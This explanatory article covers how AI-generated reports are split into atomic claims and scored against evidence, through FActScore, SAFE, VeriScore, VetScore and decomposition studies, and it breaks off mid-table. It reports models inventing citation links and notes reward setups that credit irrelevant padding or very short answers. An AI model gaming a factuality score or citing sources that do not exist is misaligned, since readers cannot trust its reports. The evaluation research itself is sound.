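# Atomic claims linked to evidence in AI-generated reports

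## What it means to link a claim to evidence

Claim-level evidence linking means writing or checking a report so that each small statement has its own pointer to whatever supports it, such as a passage in a source, a calculation or a measurement. Researchers work on it mainly for the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these can produce a fluent sentence whether or not any source supports it. Most of these systems now cite web pages, but a citation at the end of a paragraph leaves the reader to work out which statements the page supports and where on the page to look.

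Checking the citations in an AI-generated report can take a lot of work. A deep research agent is an AI system that searches many sources over many steps and writes a cited report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports about 113 links per query from an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 41 from OpenAI's agent. Few readers will open 113 pages, and those who do must still find the right sentence on each. Small claims with precise links should reduce that work, but it is still unclear whether they do in practice, or whether someone who checks a report claim by claim will notice a mistake in the reasoning that joins the claims.

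### An invented example: the night bus

Suppose a city council asks an AI system for a report on one of its night buses. This example and its figures are invented. The report makes five claims.

| | Claim | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The council cut the fare from $3 to $2 on 1 March. | Council minutes |
| C2 | Mean nightly boardings were 400 in February and 480 in April. | Log of the bus's passenger counter |
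| C3 | Boardings rose by 20%. | Computation from C2: (480 − 400) / 400 |
| C4 | The fare cut caused the rise. | Inference from C1 and C3 |
| C5 | Cutting fares on all night lines would raise boardings by about 20%. | Inference from C4 |

The evidence supports C1 to C3. The fares and the date are in the minutes, both averages are in the log, and the division is correct. But the report omits two facts. A metro line closed in April, which could have sent passengers to the bus regardless of the fare. Nightly fare revenue also fell from $1,200 (400 boardings at $3) to $960 (480 at $2), which a council would want to know before cutting fares on every night line.

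An inference is a step from some claims to a further claim, and it can fail even when every starting claim is true. The step to C4 could fail this way because the fare cut could explain the rise in boardings that followed it, but so could the metro closure alone. C5 is no better supported than C4, and it also assumes that passengers on other lines would respond as these did.

### Splitting a text into claims

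An atomic claim states one piece of information that a checker can judge as supported or unsupported on its own. Decomposition means splitting a text into such claims, by hand or with a language model. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes what is now the dominant routine for checking long texts automatically. A decomposer splits the text, a retriever looks for evidence on each claim, and a verifier, which can also be a person, judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The share of claims that the evidence supports is the text's factual precision, which a 2023 method called FActScore computes.

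However, "one piece of information" has no fixed size. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence splits into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and then "California exists". They conclude that splitting has no clear endpoint, and they leave atomicity out of their criteria for good claims. Their criteria are whether each claim must be true if the source text is true (entailment), whether the claims together capture everything verifiable in the text (coverage), and whether each claim keeps the context it needs.

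*MedSNIP* (2026), a project on medical fact-checking, varies the size of a claim with the kind of text. In consumer health information, a sentence listing three side effects of a drug becomes three claims. In clinical vignettes (short patient cases), a causal chain stays a single claim. That seems sensible, since the chain is usually what needs judging in a patient case.

The size of a claim also changes the score. Liu and colleagues use the example of a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. If the whole sentence is one claim, it fails when the year is wrong, even if the population is correct. If it is shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", it no longer specifies which year or territory to check. They keep the core statement and attach the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, so the sentence counts as three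 units and a wrong year makes only one of them fail. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting statements that a model has made up, is stricter. It splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts and counts the sentence as supported only if the document supports all five.

Splitting usually also requires some decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the text around it. For example, "Boardings rose by 20%" has to become "Mean nightly boardings on the night bus rose by 20% between February and April". *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines the task by two conditions: the new sentence must make sense with nothing before it, and it must be true in exactly the circumstances in which the original was true in its context. One of the paper's examples is a Wikipedia sentence that opens with "Their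 best result thus far". To stand alone, the sentence needs the name of the Croatia national football team in place of "their", and the added words "in the FIFA World Cup".

Leaving context out of a claim can reverse its verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear by itself, but a verifier may find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false. They therefore count missing context as a fault only if restoring it would change the verdict, which is a more practical test than asking people whether a claim looks complete.

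Decontextualising a sentence can remove some of its meaning by design. Choi and colleagues let their annotators delete connecting words such as "therefore", and the rewritten sentence need not keep what the original only implied. For example, if someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the reply that its best result was reaching the 2018 final implies "no", but the decontextualised sentence need not preserve that answer. Decomposition can have a similar effect. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI answer service, gives the example of a sentence advising a user to call their provider because the charge may be reversible and other users report success in disputing it. The audit identifies at least three claims in the sentence: that the user should call, that the charge may be reversible, and that others report success. None of these claims includes the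 "because", so a verifier could confirm all three without checking whether the last two are a good reason for the call.

### Does it resolve, does it support, is it true?

An evidence link is a recorded connection from a claim to the passage, computation or observation offered in its support. Three questions about it are easy to confuse: whether the link resolves (leads to something a reader can open), whether the evidence supports the claim, and whether the claim is true.

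Software can check whether a link resolves without understanding the page. Rao and colleagues call a web link non-resolving if it returns an error or fails to connect. They class a non-resolving link as stale if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has a copy, which shows that the page once existed. If the archive has no copy, they class the link as hallucinated, meaning that the model probably made it up, though this is an estimate because the archive is incomplete. Across ten models and agents, 5 to 18% of links did not resolve and 3 to 13% were hallucinated. This part of the problem looks fixable, because when the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links as they worked, the non-resolving share fell below 1% for each.

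Linked evidence supports a claim when the evidence, taken as given, warrants the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this. An evaluator puts the claim into the sentence "According to this source, …" and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree. The claim must first be understandable by itself. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader cannot tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is understandable, and a passage with his birth date and the album's release date supports it. The test deliberately does not assess whether the claim is true, and the paper leaves the quality of the source to other methods.

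A citation can link to a working page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested links and support separately in reports from 14 models. For the eleven closed commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts in only 39 to 77% of cases. A language model judged whether the facts were supported, and the researchers reviewed just 50 to 100 of these judgements by hand, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. They call this measure "factual accuracy", although it measures support by the cited page. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2026), a survey of 134 papers, found that terminology is inconsistent across the field. Human-written text has weak citations too. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) reports that about 30% of the claims its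 annotators examined in the bodies of biographical articles lacked support in their publicly accessible sources.

A claim can be "unsupported" because a source contradicts it or because the source doesn't address it. *eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels evidence as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant, because a reader should react differently to these two cases. The counter log would contradict C2 if it gave 410 boardings for April, and would be irrelevant if it came from another bus line.

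A verdict on support also depends on the text the verifier sees. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares a system that retrieves passages from documents with one that consults a wiki compiled by a language model. Its first version reported that the cited evidence supported 40.2% of the wiki system's cited claims and 18.9% of the retrieval system's. The paper later corrected this analysis because the verifier had seen cut-off passages for 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims, but complete passages for all of the wiki system's. It also notes that even the corrected figures measure whether a claim follows from what the system cited, which for the wiki system is a digest written by a model. They don't measure whether the claim follows from the original document.

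Truth is harder to establish than support, and support is only a partial guide to it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) split chatbot answers into atomic claims and compared their factuality on a scale up to 5. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, which is far from a guarantee of truth, and claims with no support in any page the search had returned averaged 2.84. Claims supported only by pages that ChatGPT had found but never cited averaged 3.33, nearly as high as the cited ones, so a claim without a link to evidence may still have evidence behind it.

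The answers can differ in the night bus example. If the passenger counter missed everyone who boarded by the rear door, the link from C2 to the log would still resolve and the log would still support C2, but C2 would be false. C4 may well be true, but the report doesn't give enough reason to believe it.

### Kinds of support

A verdict of "supported" doesn't show how the evidence supports the claim. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) asked four commercial AI systems for the quarterly revenue of a fictional company, Acme, whose report for that quarter gives total revenue as $847.2 million. One system repeated the bare figure, and another quoted some of the words around it. A third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth paraphrased and treated "revenue" as the same thing as "total revenue", which may not be what the user meant. All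 four answers count as supported. If the user asks instead whether Acme is doing well, no passage in the report contains the answer, and the system has to decide what "well" means.

Sarkar and colleagues propose five categories for how a source can support a claim: direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction (the claim must be true if the source is), induction (the source makes the claim likely) and support that depends on additional assumptions. Even inferring "an animal sat on the mat" from "The cat sat on the mat" requires the assumption that a cat is an animal. The researchers worry that the last category could therefore cover cases meant for the others, because almost any inference has some unstated premise. This is a workshop proposal, and nobody has yet shown that annotators can apply the categories consistently.

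Their list concerns how a statement relates to a text. Reports also contain computed figures and observations, which need different checks. A reader can redo a computation, as with C3, but accepting the result usually takes more than correct arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, which add up to 558. To accept 558 minutes as the trilogy's length, the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions.

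An observation such as the counter log behind C2 usually can't be repeated, so the reader has to judge how far to trust the instrument and whoever kept the record. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) makes a related distinction for AI agents that investigate operational incidents and write up a diagnosis. It separates evidence the agents observed from a model's own inference, and criticises existing checkers for treating all supporting evidence as interchangeable. For example, an agent's guess about why a server failed should carry less weight than the server's error log.

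When a claim is inferred from other claims, its link points back to them in the report. C4, for example, links to C1 and C3. A reader who finds both sound still has to consider other explanations for the rise, such as the metro line, which the linked evidence doesn't mention. Some formats, such as argument maps, show these steps by drawing which reasons support or oppose which conclusions. Others, such as nanopublications, focus on the single claim, publishing one machine-readable assertion with a record of its origin.

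### Two expectations

Small linked claims are useful because they are quick to check. A council member could confirm C1 to C3 in a few minutes, without reading the full meeting minutes or the whole log, and could see at once that C4 and C5 have no source of their own. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work in which finer-grained links between text and evidence made human checking faster.

Splitting a report into atomic claims may instead scatter the reasoning that the reader has to judge. The council's decision depends on C4, C5 and two facts that appear in no claim, but the reassuring ticks are beside C1 to C3. Chu and colleagues are interested in fine-grained evidence, but they consider atomic claims "misaligned with how users read" and link whole sentences instead. Sarkar and colleagues worry that a reader who sees the label "supported" may not ask how the evidence supports the claim.

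## FActScore: grading biographies one fact at a time

Most methods for checking AI-generated text claim by claim follow an approach that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed on short biographies in *FActScore*. They thought a single verdict on a whole text, or even on a sentence, loses too much information. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it didn't. The researchers therefore counted atomic facts, each containing one piece of information, and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. Biographies suited this method because they contain many names and dates and few opinions.

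### From a biography to a score

The researchers chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the very famous to the obscure, and gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" with each name. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, wrote the biographies without searching for information. PerplexityAI, a search engine built around a language model, ran a search first.

InstructGPT then split every sentence into atomic facts, which human annotators corrected. They split 18% of these facts further and merged 34%, so even for plain biographies the size of a fact was a matter of judgement. Other annotators with fact-checking experience looked up each fact in the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person.

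The score of one biography y is its factual precision:

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × (number of facts in A_y that the knowledge source supports)

Here A_y is the list of atomic facts in the biography and |A_y| is how many there are. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered.

One generated sentence says Ylona Garcia has appeared in several TV shows and names three of them. The annotators' list for this sentence, slightly reworded, has eight facts.

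| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several TV shows | Supported |
| She has been on *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a TV show | Supported |
| She has been on *Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a TV show | Irrelevant |
| She has been on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | Irrelevant |

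If this sentence were the whole biography, f(y) would be 4/8, or 50%. Three of the four supported facts come from *ASAP*, the only one of the three shows that Wikipedia confirms, so a reader might judge the sentence more harshly. The two irrelevant facts describe shows that matter here only if Garcia was in them. The paper's figures for ChatGPT imply that irrelevant facts stay in the denominator. Of the labels, 50.0% were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant", and dividing 50.0 by their total, 85.8, gives the published score of 58.3%. Without the irrelevant facts, the Garcia sentence would score 4/6, or 67%.

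If the same model scored 90% on a second person and declined to write about a third, its FActScore would be 70%, because the average leaves out refusals.

### What the 2023 systems scored

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts declined | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

These systems are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the pattern of errors is more useful. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems did worse towards the end of a biography. PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying from the right Wikipedia page, but it often copied search results about something else. For example, its biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes. Leaving out irrelevant facts raises its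 score to about 85%.

PerplexityAI's citations were little help in finding the errors. It attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

### How closely the automatic version matched people

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, a retriever finds five passages on the person's Wikipedia page, and another language model uses them to label each fact true or false. Some variants add a second test that estimates from the retrieved text how likely each word of the fact is. The best variant for each system came within 2 percentage points of the human score. The researchers then scored 6,500 biographies, 500 from each of twelve models and 500 by human writers, which would have cost $26,000 by hand. Every model scored below the human-written biographies.

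However, matching the average is much easier than judging each fact correctly, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that 70 of 100 facts are supported, and the checker wrongly passes 15 facts and wrongly fails 15 others. It still reports 70%, but half of the facts it flags are fine and it misses half of the unsupported ones. Similarly, one variant gave PerplexityAI a score of 71.6%, almost exactly the human figure of 71.5%, but its F1 score for picking out unsupported facts was only 51 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that are actually unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that the checker flags. The best checker of individual facts, ChatGPT with retrieval, reached an F1 score of 88 on InstructGPT's biographies but only 66 on PerplexityAI's.

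So the automatic score was good enough for its purpose of ranking models, but much less useful to a reader who wants to know which sentence to distrust.

### Testing the assumptions

The paper states three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. It also acknowledges that the score doesn't account for what a biography leaves out.

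FActScore assumes that whether a source supports a fact is beyond debate. This mostly holds for biographies, where two annotators agreed on about 91% of facts. When they disagreed, the fact was usually arguable. For example, Wikipedia's page on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor but also says someone else had invented the metal detector some forty years before his patent. Agreement can be lower in other settings. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 300 claims from biographies and general answers and agreed on 78%. That sample was deliberately harder, with equal numbers of claims that software had accepted and rejected.

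**FActScore weights every fact equally.** This is convenient but hard to defend as a description of what readers need. A wrong birthplace lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong film title, and stating that a TV show is a TV show counts as much as getting either of those right.

**FActScore assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself.** Wikipedia sometimes does. The text of its page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table on the same page gave 2008. Gaps in the source seem to be a bigger problem. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 facts about obscure people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for three, including one about a memoir that the author's Wikipedia page didn't mention. When Amatya and colleagues switched from checking biographies by web search to checking them against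 each person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 percentage points and different models scored highest.

Factual precision measures only the accuracy of what a text states, so it doesn't penalize omissions. Factual recall is the share of the expected facts that a text contains. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can also raise its precision by writing less. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, a model trained mainly on short questions averaged 0.6 claims per biography. Its precision was 37%, slightly above the untrained model's 35%, but its recall was only 2%, compared with the untrained model's 47%.

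The formula is also a pure count, so the order of the facts makes no difference to it.

### Scoring the night bus report

The night bus report from the previous section can score 60% or 100% with the council minutes and the counter log as its knowledge source. The source supports C1 to C3, but it doesn't show that the fare cut caused the rise (C4) or that other lines would respond in the same way (C5). The report scores 3 of 5 if C4 and C5 count as unsupported, or 3 of 3 if the checker drops them on the grounds that no document could settle them.

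I would trust the 60% more, because it at least shows that something needs checking. But a report with the wrong date and the wrong fare could also get 60%, and those mistakes are much easier to fix than a bad causal argument. The score is also easy to raise without improving the argument. Adding five true statements copied from the log would bring the report to 8 of 10, but the case for cutting fares on every line would be just as weak. Neither version of the score depends on whether the report mentions the metro closure.

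### SAFE and VeriScore: searching the web and counting what is missing

FActScore needs one trusted article per subject, which few topics outside biography have. In 2024 Wei and colleagues published SAFE, which checks each claim with Google Search instead. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes the extra steps this requires. A claim such as "His notable film credits include The Game" doesn't work as a search query because it doesn't name the person, so SAFE has a model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then decide whether it is relevant enough to check. When Song and colleagues tried this on five texts, the relevance step removed 11% of the claims, but more than half of those were relevant.

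SAFE also added a recall term. If a text makes N claims and the evidence supports S of them, then:

- precision P = S / N
- recall R_K = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. With K = 5, the version of the night bus report that drops the inferences has a precision of 3/3, a recall of 3/5 and an F1@K of 0.75. F1@K therefore penalises very short answers. The formulas are still in use, for example in *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting long answers.

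But R_K measures only how many claims are supported, whatever they are about. If the bus report added two true statements about the colour of the bus and the name of its driver, its F1@K would rise to a perfect 1, even though it still didn't mention the metro closure. Researchers usually set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so a model's score also depends on how much the other models wrote. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

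VeriScore, Song and colleagues' method, keeps web search and F1@K but changes which claims are counted. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with details such as time and place, and leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. The extracting model is also given the neighbouring sentences, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from short stories and 2.31 from continuations of non-fiction books. Three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements, but they were instructed to favour lists with little unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for.

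VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" both when search results contradict it and when they don't settle it. When people checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% unsettled. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, among claims on which both human labellers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

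Song and colleagues also describe a problem with claims that connect other claims. One of their examples says that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. As with the "because" in the Reddit answer from the previous section, confirming the parts doesn't confirm the link between them. If the checker keeps the sentence whole, it often won't find a page that makes the connection. C4 has the same form, so VeriScore would probably extract it and mark it unsupported. It might skip C5 as a hypothetical, which would give the bus report a third score, 3 of 4.

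### OpenFActScore: the same recipe with open models

The original automatic version relied on commercial models, which cost money and can be withdrawn by their owners. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt it to run on freely downloadable models. It uses Olmo to split text into facts and Gemma to check them. Across ten models, its scores correlated with the original's at over 0.99.

The scores themselves were lower, though. OpenFActScore gave GPT-4 50%, while the two original automatic versions had given it 73% and 60%. Scores depend heavily on the checker. For InstructGPT's biographies, which people had scored at 42.5%, using Qwen as the checker gave 42.8% and using Olmo gave 67.1%. A FActScore is therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with others from the same splitter, checker and source.

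### From measuring models to training them

By 2026 researchers were using these scores to train models as well as to measure them. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five published methods for making models more factual, several of which reward supported claims. None of the methods substantially improved the model when all were compared on the same test. The training runs were smaller than the originals, so this doesn't show that the methods can't work.

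The reward used by one method, FactGRPO, gave nearly as much credit for a true but irrelevant claim as for a relevant one, and it rose as biographies contained more irrelevant claims. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained some. The other methods that wrote at length had similar or higher shares, up to about 46%, so the training may not have caused the padding, but the reward did nothing to discourage it. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims from the count, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. Those drops are probably too large, because the model that judged relevance also excluded many relevant claims.

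### Weighing facts by importance and by harm

Two other projects from 2026 drop the assumption that all facts matter equally. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) replaces the target number K with a list of reference facts drawn from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, and these ratings determine the fact's weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the reference facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of the list. In the night bus example, this could finally penalise the answer for omitting the metro closure, if the search finds a document about it.

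They tested six models and concluded that models have higher precision than recall and cover the few most important facts better than the full list. The first conclusion fits their biography results, but on LongFact, a set of questions across 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision also looks oddly low on biographies of the same 183 people that FActScore used, at only 6 to 14%. The reference lists for those people averaged just 11 facts, and most of the failed claims were absent from the evidence rather than contradicted by it, so a likely reason is that retrieval found too little evidence.

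VetScore applies weights to precision. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, designed it for AI answers to veterinary questions, where a wrong drug dose can kill an animal and a wrong publication year can't. It checks each claim against the excerpts that the answer cites. A language model also rates, from 1 to 5, how much harm could follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. The score is

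Σ w_i^p v_i / Σ w_i^p

where w_i is the harm rating of claim i, and v_i is 1 if the excerpts support the claim and 0 if they don't. The exponent p is 2.426, which the researchers chose so that claims rated 5 carry half of the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. With p = 0, every claim would weigh the same and the formula would reduce to FActScore's f(y).

Suppose an answer contains a dose (rated 5), a remark about a study's design (rated 2) and the study's year (rated 1). Their weights are about 49.6, 5.4 and 1. If one of these three claims lacks support, plain precision is 67%, whichever claim it is. VetScore is 11% if the unsupported claim is the dose and 98% if it is the year.

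The researchers tested the method on 4,986 claims, each rated by three veterinary students or practitioners. These experts agreed less about harm than about support (0.46 against 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The best models' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.78 for support and 0.76 for harm. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the weighted score had a correlation of 0.77 with the score computed from the experts' ratings, slightly lower than the unweighted score's 0.79. The harm ratings helped only when the researchers added up the unsupported harm in a passage without dividing by the passage's total weight. In that case, they raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.74. Nobody asked the experts to judge whole passages, so it is unclear whether vets would find the weighted score more useful. VetScore also doesn't address omissions.

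Weighting claims by harm could suit reports like the one on the night bus, where the riskiest claims are the inferences. If C4 were rated 4, C5 were rated 5 and the three supported claims were rated 2 each, the report would score 17% instead of 60%. This works only if the checker counts the inferences, because a claim it drops as uncheckable doesn't affect the score.

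## Does splitting claims make automatic checking more accurate?

FActScore and its successors split a text to get claims they can count. Splitting might also make the verdicts more accurate, since a short claim should be easier to check than a long one. To test this, researchers give a checker the same claim whole and in pieces, combine the verdicts on the pieces, and compare how often each approach is right. The results are mixed, and the clearest published gain comes from an experiment in which people had already done much of the checking.

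### The same rumours, whole and in pieces

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because researchers had not looked closely enough at which evidence goes with which sub-claim (an atomic claim inside a larger claim). They took 399 complex rumours from PHEMEPlus, a dataset that pairs Twitter posts about five breaking news events with articles published within two days. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators marked the sentences relevant to each sub-claim and labelled the sub-claim true, false or unverified.

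Qwen3-14B, an open model, judged whether each rumour as a whole was true or false. The test excluded rumours labelled "unverified". In the unsplit version, the model read the rumour and all the evidence. In the matched-evidence version, it read each sub-claim with the sentences annotators had marked for it. In the repeated-evidence version, it read all the evidence again after each sub-claim.

The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. F1 falls when the model applies a label wrongly or misses cases where it belongs. A perfect score here is 1.

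| Dataset | What the model read | Macro-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEMEPlus | Whole rumour | 0.564 | |
| | Sub-claims, matched evidence, human verdicts on each | 0.627 | +0.0625 |
| | Sub-claims, repeated evidence, human verdicts on each | 0.587 | +0.0229 |
| | Sub-claims, repeated evidence, no verdicts | 0.581 | +0.0165 |
| | Sub-claims, matched evidence, no verdicts | 0.549 | −0.0158 |
| MMM-Fact | Whole claim | 0.755 | |
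| | Sub-claims, repeated evidence, no verdicts | 0.688 | −0.0672 |
| COVID-Fact | Whole claim | 0.737 | |
| | Sub-claims, repeated evidence, no verdicts | 0.725 | −0.0113 |

The gain of 0.0625 is the paper's main positive result, but the model achieved it only when it was also given the annotators' verdict on every sub-claim. Without those verdicts, matched evidence did slightly worse than leaving the rumour whole. Even with the verdicts, repeated evidence changed the result on PHEMEPlus by only 0.0229, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

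In practice, software would have to supply the verdicts on the sub-claims. When Qwen predicted these verdicts, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. The 0.596 is higher than the score for whole rumours, but it came from a smaller test set and varied by about 0.036 between runs, and people had still chosen the evidence. Qwen's predictions were also poor. It found 31% of the false sub-claims, and only 28% of the sub-claims it labelled false were actually false.

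Akhter and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that a cautious labeller, which often answers "unverified", does less damage than one that commits to wrong answers. With matched evidence, the more cautious of their two labellers led to a score of 0.584, no better than the 0.596 from the other, Qwen, and its results varied far more between runs.

The test used 163 claims from COVID-Fact and 1,181 complex claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects. Each MMM-Fact claim came with six to ten sources. Neither dataset marks evidence for individual sub-claims, so the researchers could test only repeated evidence. The loss on MMM-Fact is too large to be due to chance, but the loss on COVID-Fact could be.

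### Other comparisons

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, ran a simpler test in which checkers compared sentences, mostly written by language models, with documents supplied in advance. Each checker judged the whole sentence, then separately judged the facts in it, typically two to four. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported sentences equal weight, from 75.3% to 75.6%. Among seven smaller checkers, four improved and three got worse, with changes from −3.3 to +1.2 points. Splitting cost two to four times as much, so the researchers advised against it until it showed a clear benefit. These checkers are now old, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

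In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examine the conflicting results and describe a trade-off in which simpler claims are easier to verify but splitting adds errors. According to Akhter and colleagues' summary of that work, the outcome depends on how the splitting is defined and how evidence is attached to each piece.

Splitting can also make a model's checking less accurate. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) tested claims involving numbers and dates. Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten separate chains of reasoning about each claim, each with a verdict, and a second model picked the most promising chain. Breaking the claim into yes/no sub-questions lowered macro-F1 from 0.532 to 0.518. When the final verdict was instead decided by majority vote, sub-questions hardly changed the score (0.462 without them, 0.464 with them).

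Chungkham and colleagues blame the loss on "reasoning drift", in which a model abandons a correct line of reasoning because it misreads or overanalyses other information. In one example, a model working without sub-questions checked the claim that money sent to Kenya from abroad had passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gave that figure and another gave $3,718 million, which is about the same amount, but the model called the evidence conflicting. The researchers think that sub-questions about side issues cause more of this drift, but they don't count how often this happens.

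The drop in score comes almost entirely from claims whose correct label was "conflicting", where F1 fell from 0.403 to 0.352. This is surprising, because splitting seems most likely to help when a claim is partly right.

In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) do report that fact-checking is more accurate when their system splits a claim, checks the split against fixed rules and repairs it. They tested the system on five public datasets with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to compare claims with evidence. However, they kept only claims they could class as supported or refuted. From PubHealth, a set of health claims, they dropped those rated unproven or a mixture of true and false, which made up about 44% of the test set. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the partly true claims on which Chungkham and colleagues saw a loss.

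### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how they combine the verdicts on sub-claims into an overall verdict. One rumour in Akhter and colleagues' data is that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Three of its four sub-claims are true, but the number is wrong, because the plane carried 150 people, including six crew. The rumour is still labelled "true" overall, on the grounds that a small error in an early report matters less than the crash.

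Tang and colleagues accept a claim only if every sub-claim is supported, so their rule would reject this one. Tran and colleagues follow the majority of the sub-claims, which gives the right answer here. But a majority rule would also accept a statement that gave a drug's name, maker and approval date correctly but got the dose wrong. Akhter and colleagues instruct Qwen to weigh the sub-claims by importance when it classifies the claim.

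Requiring every part to pass also lets small errors build up. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of supported facts and its errors are independent, it will accept only about 81% of fully supported claims that contain four facts (0.95⁴). It will also reject more unsupported claims, because each part is another chance to reject. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on which effect is larger for a particular checker, which fits the mixed changes Tang and colleagues found.

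Whether splitting helps probably depends mostly on how it affects the evidence the model receives. Tang and colleagues supplied the right document from the start, so splitting couldn't improve the search, though they note that it may still be needed to find evidence. Akhter and colleagues repeated the evidence, which made the prompt much longer without adding information. They cut off any text beyond a fixed limit, so some of the loss on MMM-Fact may come from the prompt's length rather than from splitting.

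### What a good split needs

If a claim is split badly, the verdict can be wrong even when the evidence is checked correctly. The table gives one example of a failure for each of five properties that a good split should have. Some of the example sentences are shortened.

| Property | Original sentence | Faulty result | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity: one piece of information per claim | The vaccine, tested on 3,200 volunteers, cut symptoms by 35%. | The sentence stays whole. | A wrong number of volunteers fails the whole claim. |
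| Decontextualisation: the claim makes sense alone | Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the Nobel Prize in 1921. | "He won the Nobel Prize in 1921." | A checker can't tell who "he" is. |
| Faithfulness: the claim adds nothing | The bridge collapsed. | "The bridge collapsed and the road was blocked." | The original doesn't mention a road. |
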